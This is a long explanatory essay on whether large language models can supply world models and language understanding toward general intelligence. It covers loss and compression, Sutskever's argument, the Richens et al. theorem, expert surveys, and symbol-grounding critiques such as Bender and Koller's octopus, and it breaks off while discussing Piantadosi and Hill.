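# Large language models as building blocks toward general intelligence: what they understand of the world and what they lack

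## What a language model is, and what it would have to supply

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a huge body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers now also train their leading models on images, give them practice on tasks with checkable answers, and connect them to software for searching, running programs and keeping notes. The results have persuaded some researchers that language models will develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and perform the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Others expect the approach to stop progressing well before that point.

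That disagreement includes a narrower question about superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would have to know how the world works, and people would have to be able to talk to it. Could a network that learns mainly by predicting text supply both, whatever else the system contained, and what would still be missing?

### Predicting the next token

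A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To produce text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

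Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. That measure is the loss, the average number of bits of surprise per token:

L = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(x₁) + log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Suppose a text begins "Water boils at" and continues "100 degrees Celsius". The model gives "100" a probability of 1/4, then "degrees" 1/2, then "Celsius" 1/2. The whole continuation has a probability of 1/16, and the losses on the three tokens are 2, 1 and 1 bits, an average of about 1.33. If more training raises the probability of "100" to 1/2, the average falls to 1 bit. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of about 16.6 bits on each token. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Training works out which small change to each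 weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text.

These formulas contain no term for truth or the physical world. A network that has seen the sentence about boiling water often enough can complete it by rote. If the sentence begins with "On the summit of Everest", however, the rote answer leads to a high loss, because an accurate text will continue with a number near 70. The network might lower its loss on such cases by storing more sentences or by learning to represent how pressure affects boiling. An observer cannot tell from the loss alone which of these happened.

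### From text predictor to deployed system

This first and largest stage, pretraining, yields a model that continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, so developers train it further. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, describes two forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follow pretraining. In the older form, people reward the answers they like, which pushes the model toward agreeable ways of expressing what it has already stored. In the newer form, the model practises on tasks such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, a program checks each answer, and training adjusts the model according to whether the answer passed.

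Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to the newer form, but says that the bulk of what models know still comes from pretraining, mostly on text. This makes evidence about current products hard to interpret, because when one of them solves a hard problem, the success could come from the text, the images, the practice or the surrounding software, and a score alone doesn't show which.

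Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and a deployed system can hold information in three places. The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as French grammar or the boiling point of water. The context window holds the text the model can take into account at one time, such as the current conversation and any documents the user has pasted in. Everything else has to be stored in outside files, which affect the model only when the harness, the software around it, copies a passage into the context window.

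If a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday, the model can take it into account for the rest of that conversation, but its weights don't change. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the model has no record of the allergy unless the harness saved a note and adds it to the conversation. Researchers still disagree about whether good enough notes could substitute for continual learning, the acquisition of lasting knowledge after training.

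### World models

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. The most exact one comes from research on reinforcement learning and has three ingredients: a state (how things stand), an action, and a transition from one state to the next. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a learned system that approximates

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

which is the probability of the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the present state and the action a. In chess the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the transition leads to the position after it. A chess player can see the whole state. A driver cannot, since a parked van may hide a child, and so has to estimate the state from what has come into view so far. The definition allows for this: the model may infer the state from the history of observations and actions.

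By this standard a language model is trivially a model of text. The text so far is the state, adding a token is the action, and the longer text is the next state. Researchers disagree about whether the network also represents the things the text describes. If it does, a sentence about a vase on a tilting shelf would change something inside the network that stands for the vase, and that change would affect what the network predicts will happen to the vase.

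Many writers use the term "world model" more loosely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes mental world models as compressed models that capture cause and effect and that a mind can run as simulations. She also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Working that out requires a simulator that includes gravity.

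Whether a language model "has a world model" is too coarse a question to settle. We have to ask which questions the world model could be used to answer, and how much work its user would have to do. A world model, like a map, needs a reader, and Mitchell points out that we still poorly understand what plays that role inside a brain or a network.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Much of the argument about whether language models understand anything comes from people using "understanding" to mean three different things. Sometimes it means giving the right answers and doing the right things, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Sometimes it means having an accurate internal model of the subject. And sometimes it means using words that refer to things, so that "kettle" is about kettles and isn't just a token that often appears near "boil".

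Correct behaviour does not guarantee an accurate model. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but researchers noticed that it was more likely to label a picture malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside the malignant lesions in their data. Changing the test tends to expose such shortcuts. Another system had learned to play the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance plummeted when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. Good behaviour under changed conditions is therefore much better evidence of an internal model than good behaviour on the original test, though it still isn't proof.

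Many philosophers think an accurate model does not guarantee reference either. Scholars of Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete, can tell that one group of signs marks a total because the figures above it add up. They have found a real regularity in the accounts without knowing what most of the surrounding words mean.

A 2022 poll asked natural language processing researchers whether some models trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The answers, which Mitchell reproduces, split almost evenly. A respondent could reasonably have agreed if they took "understand" to be about behaviour and disagreed if they took it to be about reference, so the split doesn't clearly show that researchers disagreed about what the models would be able to do.

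### General intelligence, and the part that language would play

The term "AGI" is also used loosely. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes it as a term from technical papers whose meaning has shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition or a test.

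Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much more demanding standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system could be tested against this definition, but the definition excludes physical work, which some researchers would regard as the hard part.

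Superintelligence is a higher standard than either of these, and some writers require it to outperform large organisations of people. What would such a system need from its language component?

A language model would have to supply enough knowledge of how the world works to predict the effects of actions that nobody has described. A look-up table of facts would not suffice, because a system with great power to act will keep producing situations that no text covers.

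The system would also need to converse, which takes more than fluency. People state their aims incompletely. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Boston does not want an itinerary with two nights in an airport, and a listener has to infer that condition or ask about it. The system then has to gather facts, often by asking people who know them, and notice when their answers conflict. It also has to report truthfully on what it found and did, including what went wrong. Next-token prediction does not directly train truthful reporting, because the loss rewards likely sentences, which may not be true.

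A system can meet one of the two requirements without the other. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman performance without access to the rules. Zidan and colleagues describe it as learning an implicit model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. This is a world model in the strict sense, and an effective one, but people can't tell MuZero what they want it to do or ask it why it made a move. Conversely, a chatbot could be fluent but have a poor grasp of cause and effect.

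### What surveys of experts found

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research, together with a survey of 475 people. According to a summary by Teun van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of past episodes, and had gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

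People often quote the 76% figure, usually to support stronger claims than it justifies. Respondents chose which themes to answer (31% took the questions on embodied AI, for example), so the figure may describe fewer than 475 people. The question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models. It was also about whether scaling would be enough, so someone who answered "very unlikely" could still expect a language model to be part of whatever succeeds.

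According to van der Weij, 67% of the survey's respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that universities and AI companies may differ in outlook simply because the people most optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies investing in them. If so, a mostly academic sample will lean sceptical for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. The survey is also old by the standards of this field, having come out a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra.

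A newer survey covered when AGI would arrive, but not which methods would produce it. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its expert panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, using the definition above. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting generally, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

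These dates deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The same survey asked for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similarly abrupt shift in earlier polls, with a 2023 survey putting a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2047, 13 years sooner than a similar survey had the year before. The review also warns that the framing of a question strongly affects the forecast. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 as the date when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, but 2116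 when the question was about automating every occupation.

### Four positions

The experts' reasons are more informative than their dates, and most of them belong to one of four positions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text well enough must learn a model of the world that produced it. A second group, mostly linguists and philosophers, replies that text contains only the forms of words, and that no amount of it can connect a word to the thing it stands for. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who long led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, want machines to learn from experience instead. LeCun mainly means the senses, which provide a far greater flow of data than text, while Silver means trial and error. The fourth position keeps the language model but limits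 it to one part of a larger system, in which other components handle what it does badly, such as lasting memory, planning or formal reasoning.

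## The case that predicting text requires modelling the world

Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made his argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had raised the common objection that a network that learns to predict what people write can only copy people. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He granted that the network learns statistics, but argued that something in the world produces those statistics. People write as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, he said, so a network that predicts their sentences well enough must have learned a good deal about these.

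If that is right, the network might even surpass the people who wrote its training text. Sutskever suggested that, if asked what a person of great insight and ability would do, it could extrapolate an answer from the ordinary people in its data, even if no such person had ever existed. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explained in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* why human ability sets no ceiling on the task. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Its author can write "8,633, 89, 97" after a single multiplication, but a reader who has seen only "8,633" has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a predictor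 has to anticipate the outcome. Someone can also misremember a date without effort, but predicting which wrong date they will give takes a close knowledge of how they think.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Commenters objected that almost any task leaves room for improvement above the human level, including the tasks that humans face. He then endorsed a narrower reading, that text prediction keeps rewarding greater ability after a network reaches human level. That seems correct, but it describes only the incentive, and a network may stop well short of the ability that the task rewards. Yudkowsky himself took it as obvious that GPT models would not learn to factorise large numbers.

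### Three cups and a coin

A story begins with a coin under the left of three cups. Ann swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, then the left and middle cups again. She lifts the cup with the coin under it, and the next word names that cup. A model can predict that word, "right", more reliably if it tracks the coin through the swaps.

The coin goes from left to middle to right, and the last swap doesn't move it, so the word is "right". A reader who tracks the coin gives that word a probability of 1 and has zero loss. If the writer picked the swaps at random, a reader who ignores them can do no better than to give each cup a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

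A network can reliably save those 1.58 bits on new stories only if something inside it changes as the coin's position changes. Such a network has a small world model in the strict sense. The state is the coin's position, the action is a swap, and three positions and three possible swaps give nine transitions to learn. Those nine transitions cover every story, while memorising whole stories would be impractical because there are 177,147 different stories with ten swaps and more than ten billion with twenty.

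The incentive is weak, though. If the story is 1,000 tokens long, tracking the coin lowers the average loss by about 0.0016 bits per token. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens, raising its probability from 50% to 52% where it occurs lowers the loss by nearly 0.003 bits per token, almost twice as much, and doesn't require tracking the coin.

Partial tracking doesn't help either. A reader who misses one random swap is left with a one-in-three guess, however carefully they followed the others. Training changes a model in small steps, and a half-built tracker doesn't improve predictions on long stories, so learning has to start on short ones, where following one swap is enough.

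Two considerations support Sutskever's argument. First, a network that can keep track of a coin may be able to use the same mechanism to predict which character is holding the letter in a novel, or which number a program will print, so the small reductions in loss add up across a large body of text. Second, once a model has learned the grammar and the common phrases, most of the loss it can still remove comes from harder predictions like these. This is the best reason to expect larger models, trained on more text, to learn more about the world and not just more about word frequencies.

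### Prediction as compression

Another version of the argument starts from data compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) returned to an equivalence between prediction and compression that goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951. According to *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), its experiments showed that language models are general-purpose compressors.

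Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the slice for the token that came next, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and so on. In the earlier example, the model gave the three tokens of "100 degrees Celsius" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so the final slice has a width of 1/16, and specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits. A receiver with the same model can recover the text by checking which slice contains the number at each step.

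Those 4 bits are also the sum of the three losses, 2, 1 and 1. The file's length is the total loss plus a small overhead for the whole text, so a lower loss means a shorter file.

This lets us compare memorised answers with a rule. Storing the answer to one cup story takes 1.58 bits and saves 1.58 bits each time that story appears. If each story appears only once, the table of answers takes up as much space as it saves. The rule's nine transitions take up the same small space however many stories there are.

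Language models are also far too small to store their training text word for word. The Decoder puts the training text of a large model at roughly 30 trillion words. A model with 300 billion weights would have to store a hundred words in each weight, so it has to rely on regularities in the text. However, ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for the space its weights take up, so it can still memorise passages that occur often. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* avoids most of this problem by measuring how well models compress texts from outside their training data.

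But a pattern in text may not hold in the world. If most writers repeat that lemmings throw themselves off cliffs, a model that expects writers to say this will compress their text better than one that doesn't. A very good model might represent how lemmings actually behave, the myth, and which writers are likely to believe it, while a weaker one might represent only the myth. A separate dispute is whether compressing what people have already written could ever produce a new idea.

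### Brown's debate with LeCun

Adam Brown, a physicist who works on Google's Gemini models, defended a similar position against Yann LeCun in *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, a public debate at Pioneer Works in late 2025. According to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown argued that predicting the next token at scale requires understanding the universe. Asked whether language models understand meaning, Brown answered "yes" and LeCun "sort of".

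Brown compared training to evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, and this simple rule produced eyes and brains. Minimising prediction error is also a simple rule, and at a large enough scale it might produce complicated machinery that nobody designed. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that "next-token predictor" describes what a network is trained to do but not how it does it. At the same level of description, people are predictors of their next sensations, which doesn't prevent them from doing algebra.

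The analogy with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce a complex mechanism, but not that it will. Evolution also produced bacteria, which reproduce successfully without a brain.

Brown's empirical evidence is stronger. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's system outscored all but about a dozen of the human contestants on problems that were not in its training data. Researchers had also found that language models contain circuits for doing mathematics that nobody had programmed. The Olympiad result is good evidence against the idea that these systems only retrieve stored answers, but weaker evidence about what text prediction teaches, since the skill may have come from reinforcement learning. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a proof can exist entirely as text, unlike the physical objects that text describes.

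LeCun replied that next-token prediction works for text because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every token a probability. He argued that nobody can do the same for everything that might happen in the next second of a video, which he called "basically an infinite list of possibilities". He also estimated that a large language model is trained on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, has taken in about the same amount of data. LeCun said that children learn intuitive physics within months, yet there were still no robots that could clear a dinner table.

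Brown answered that speed of learning isn't what matters. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he said that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but that doesn't make the cat more intelligent. Chess programs beat grandmasters even though they need far more games to learn.

Brown is right that a slow learner can end up ahead, provided that it doesn't run out of material. A chess program can keep generating games by playing against itself, but there is no comparable way to generate more human writing. Brown also does not answer LeCun's other point, that 10¹⁴ bytes of vision may contain things that 10¹⁴ bytes of text leave out. The objection that the list of possible videos is infinite applies to extending token prediction to video. It does not refute Sutskever's claim about text, because a network could learn a great deal about the physical world from descriptions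 without predicting any pixels.

### A theorem about agents

The arguments so far rest on examples and analogies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something similar about agents, systems that act to reach goals, in *General agents contain world models*. They were responding to Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal in robotics that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could react to what it finds without an internal representation. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 had seemed to rule out Brooks's idea, but Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem's "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation.

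Their own theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the whole state. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching the workshop, then picking up a wrench, then repairing a machine. A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences.

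The theorem then assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

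|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if a perfect agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent with δ = 0.5 must handle goals of 101 steps to get the same 0.1 bound. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

A researcher can extract the agent's model of the world by making it choose between bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two options over ten presses: the door opens at most six times, or it opens more than six times. The agent's first move, say left or right, commits it to one of them. "More than six" has a 65% chance, so a competent agent picks that. If the researcher moves the dividing line to seven, "at most seven" has a 62% chance and the agent switches.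 The switch shows that the door opens on roughly two-thirds of presses. The bound includes both n and δ because more presses give a finer estimate and an imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. The researcher can repeat this for every action and state without looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the rate the theorem suggests as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

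The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.001 and a perfect agent handles 51 steps, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. A capable agent could therefore be badly wrong about unlikely disasters. It could also be wrong about some causes. If the state includes both a barometer reading and the weather, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which affects the other, as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that adapting to a large enough set of changes like that tampering does require a causal model.

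The original proof shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. The proof also does not cover environments that the agent can only partly see, which include almost all real ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

For language models, the biggest limitation comes from a second theorem in the same paper, about short-sighted agents whose only goals are ones that their next action achieves or misses. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that behaves perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Pretraining doesn't give a language model goals, and it scores each next-token prediction separately. The main theorem is more relevant to a finished model working through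 long tasks in a harness. If that system can reach a wide range of distant goals in some environment, its behaviour contains a model of that environment. The system may have acquired that model from text, from reinforcement learning or from notes that the harness saved, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

### What training actually finds

Sutskever's argument infers from success at predicting text that a world model must be present, and the theorem infers the same from success at reaching goals. A perfect predictor of the cup stories, for example, must track the coin. This doesn't show that training will produce a perfect predictor, or even a good one.

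Networks often find a method simpler than modelling the world, such as relying on the rulers in the skin-lesion photographs. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a language model from 2019 that had to judge whether one sentence logically implied another. It scored very well, largely by relying on superficial features such as how many words the two sentences shared. Counting shared words fails on "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", and the model's performance dropped dramatically when researchers tested it on sentences where such shortcuts didn't work. The model was small by today's standards, so this is poor evidence about current ones.

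A network can also have too few steps to finish a calculation. Yudkowsky observed that GPT-4 had to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200, even when the author had spent days on the text. A network that has to name the right cup immediately may run out of steps if there are enough swaps. If it can write down the coin's position after each swap, the long calculation becomes a series of short ones. Sutskever similarly said in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to answer directly, but quite good when allowed to "think out loud". So a model that fails the cup test may have learned the right transitions but had too few steps to apply them.

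To learn which of these happens in a given network, researchers have to change the test or examine the network's internals, because more theory won't settle this. They did so with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of the board game Othello.

### Sutskever's later view

Sutskever has become less optimistic about what models learn from training. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he still described pretraining data as "like the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he now thought the most fundamental problem was that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

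Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first. When told about the second bug, it apologises and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between them. The same model may do extremely well on hard programming tests. He compared it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies widen the gap between test scores and practical performance by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

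Sutskever thought it plausible that evolution alone explains why people generalise better than models do in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. That explanation is much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these well too, he concluded that they probably have a better method of learning. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a language model has and knows far less, but knows it more deeply.

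This affected his view of scaling. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when companies could count on better results from more data and computing power. But pretraining data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Brown, in his debate with LeCun, had said he saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

Sutskever has changed his mind less than it may seem. In 2023 he had already said that the existing approach would go very far but would probably not be the form AGI took. His original claim was about networks that predict "well enough", and he now doubts that current training produces such networks. This is a serious admission from the argument's best-known advocate, but it is an impression, which he called "super obvious" and did not support with measurements. He also runs a company that is pursuing a different method.

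Unlike most of the industry, he also imagined superintelligence as a system like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, which would start without the knowledge for most jobs but could learn any of them by doing it. On that view, the knowledge a network absorbs from text matters less than its ability to keep learning after training. Sutskever declined to tell Patel how he would achieve this. In late August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported rumours in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that his company was about to release its first model, and noted that the company had not yet published any research.

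## The case that text alone cannot give words their meaning

Sutskever now doubts that current training gets as much out of text as it should. An older objection is that even a network that predicted text perfectly might have learned exactly which words go together without learning what any of them stands for.

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) illustrated it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds a string of unfamiliar characters, looks those up and finds more, and never reaches one they recognise. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. He thought that learning Chinese this way would be difficult but possible for a person who already has a language, since people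 decipher ancient scripts with the help of their own language and their experience of the world. A learner with no first language would have neither, and Harnad thought they could never learn what the words mean from the dictionary alone.

Harnad wrote about programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so "dog" ends up near "puppy". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's question arises for vectors too. The position of "dog" reflects how people use the word alongside other words, and it isn't obvious how that could make the vector about dogs.

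Harnad's solution was to connect some words to the senses. A system would learn from examples which visible features distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and "horse" would name whatever had those features. Definitions could then extend the vocabulary. Someone who can recognise horses and horns can learn what a unicorn is from the words "a horse with a horn". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress of definitions ends once a reader knows enough of the defining words, which leaves the question of how large that starting vocabulary must be. Harnad also thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the visual features. His argument is therefore an objection to learning from text alone, and doesn't rule out a language model that also learns from images in the right way.

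### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed the argument at language models. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between forms and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation that pairs expressions with the communicative intents they can convey, which are the things speakers want to get across or get done. On this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it. "Open the window!" and "It's stuffy in here" can both convey the wish that someone open a window, and a listener works this out from the conventional meaning of the words, the situation and a guess at the speaker's state of mind. Text records only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that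 a system trained only on text cannot learn how they relate to intents.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

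Small talk goes well because a reply only has to be coherent and friendly. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said on similar occasions. This may satisfy A, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words to sticks and bears.

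The story supports two claims. The first, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, is hard to dispute. The second, that its messages would eventually expose it, is a prediction about behaviour that has not held up well for language models. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

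Those models had read far more than two castaways' messages, including plenty about ropes and bears. But Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant. They argued that people keep thinking of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument overlooks the possibility that the octopus could learn a rule. In the three-cups example, a reader who has never seen a cup needs only nine transitions to answer every new story correctly.

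Bender and Koller also appealed to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. This is reasonable evidence that children need interaction. The television result also suggests that adding pictures to words wouldn't be enough for a child. The evidence is weaker for a network that learns in a very different way from thousands of times as much language.

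### What a learner could work out from assertions

In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a language model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. Code doesn't contain the results of running it, so they argued that the model would have no information from which to work out those results. Critics replied that programmers also write tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 after the instruction "x = 3". Most of these assertions are true, so a model trained on enough of them might work out what the instructions do. Ordinary writing contains assertions too. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions of an animal, and people are more likely to write it when it is true.

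Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far assertions could take an ideal learner. The learner may put questions to an oracle, an imaginary source that always answers correctly. Each question asks whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text on either side of them:

A(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

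Here e and e′ are the expressions, κ is the context, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide, without consulting the oracle, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If it always decides correctly, the learner has "emulated" the language's meaning.

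Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can do this for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In arithmetic, for example, the learner represents "2+6" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking whether each equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and records that string's place in the order. For "4+4" it stops at the same place, so the second program can detect that the two are equal. The search must end because "2+6" is itself one of the strings.

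The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with variables in a program or pronouns in English. The proof uses a family of programming languages that are identical except for a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a finite number n and checks whether n < M, and the learner has to represent this check well enough to tell when it equals "True". Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000, and the oracle answers yes each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001. The learner will therefore produce the same representations for both languages, and for n = 5,000 they will give the wrong answer in one of them. Asking about larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be finite but larger than every number tested.

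This result is weaker than "impossible" suggests, because the definition doesn't allow even one error, however large the number involved. If no program contained a number above a million, about 20 questions would be enough to find M, since each one can halve the range of possible values. Merrill and colleagues also say that they proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. Grounding the learner by letting it run the programs and see what they print would not help unless someone showed it M, because it would get the same yes-or-no answers, so the theorem is as much about finite evidence as about text.

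The positive result is also limited, because a learner that matches "2+6" with "8" has found that the two are equal, but not that either has anything to do with eight coconuts.

### Meaning as the role a concept plays

The octopus argument assumes that a word needs a connection to its referent, the thing it stands for, to have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that premise. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet both terms mean something. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to small pieces of gummed paper. A stamp could be a barcode, a chip inside the envelope or, for intelligent ants, a pheromone. Roughly, something is a stamp if someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

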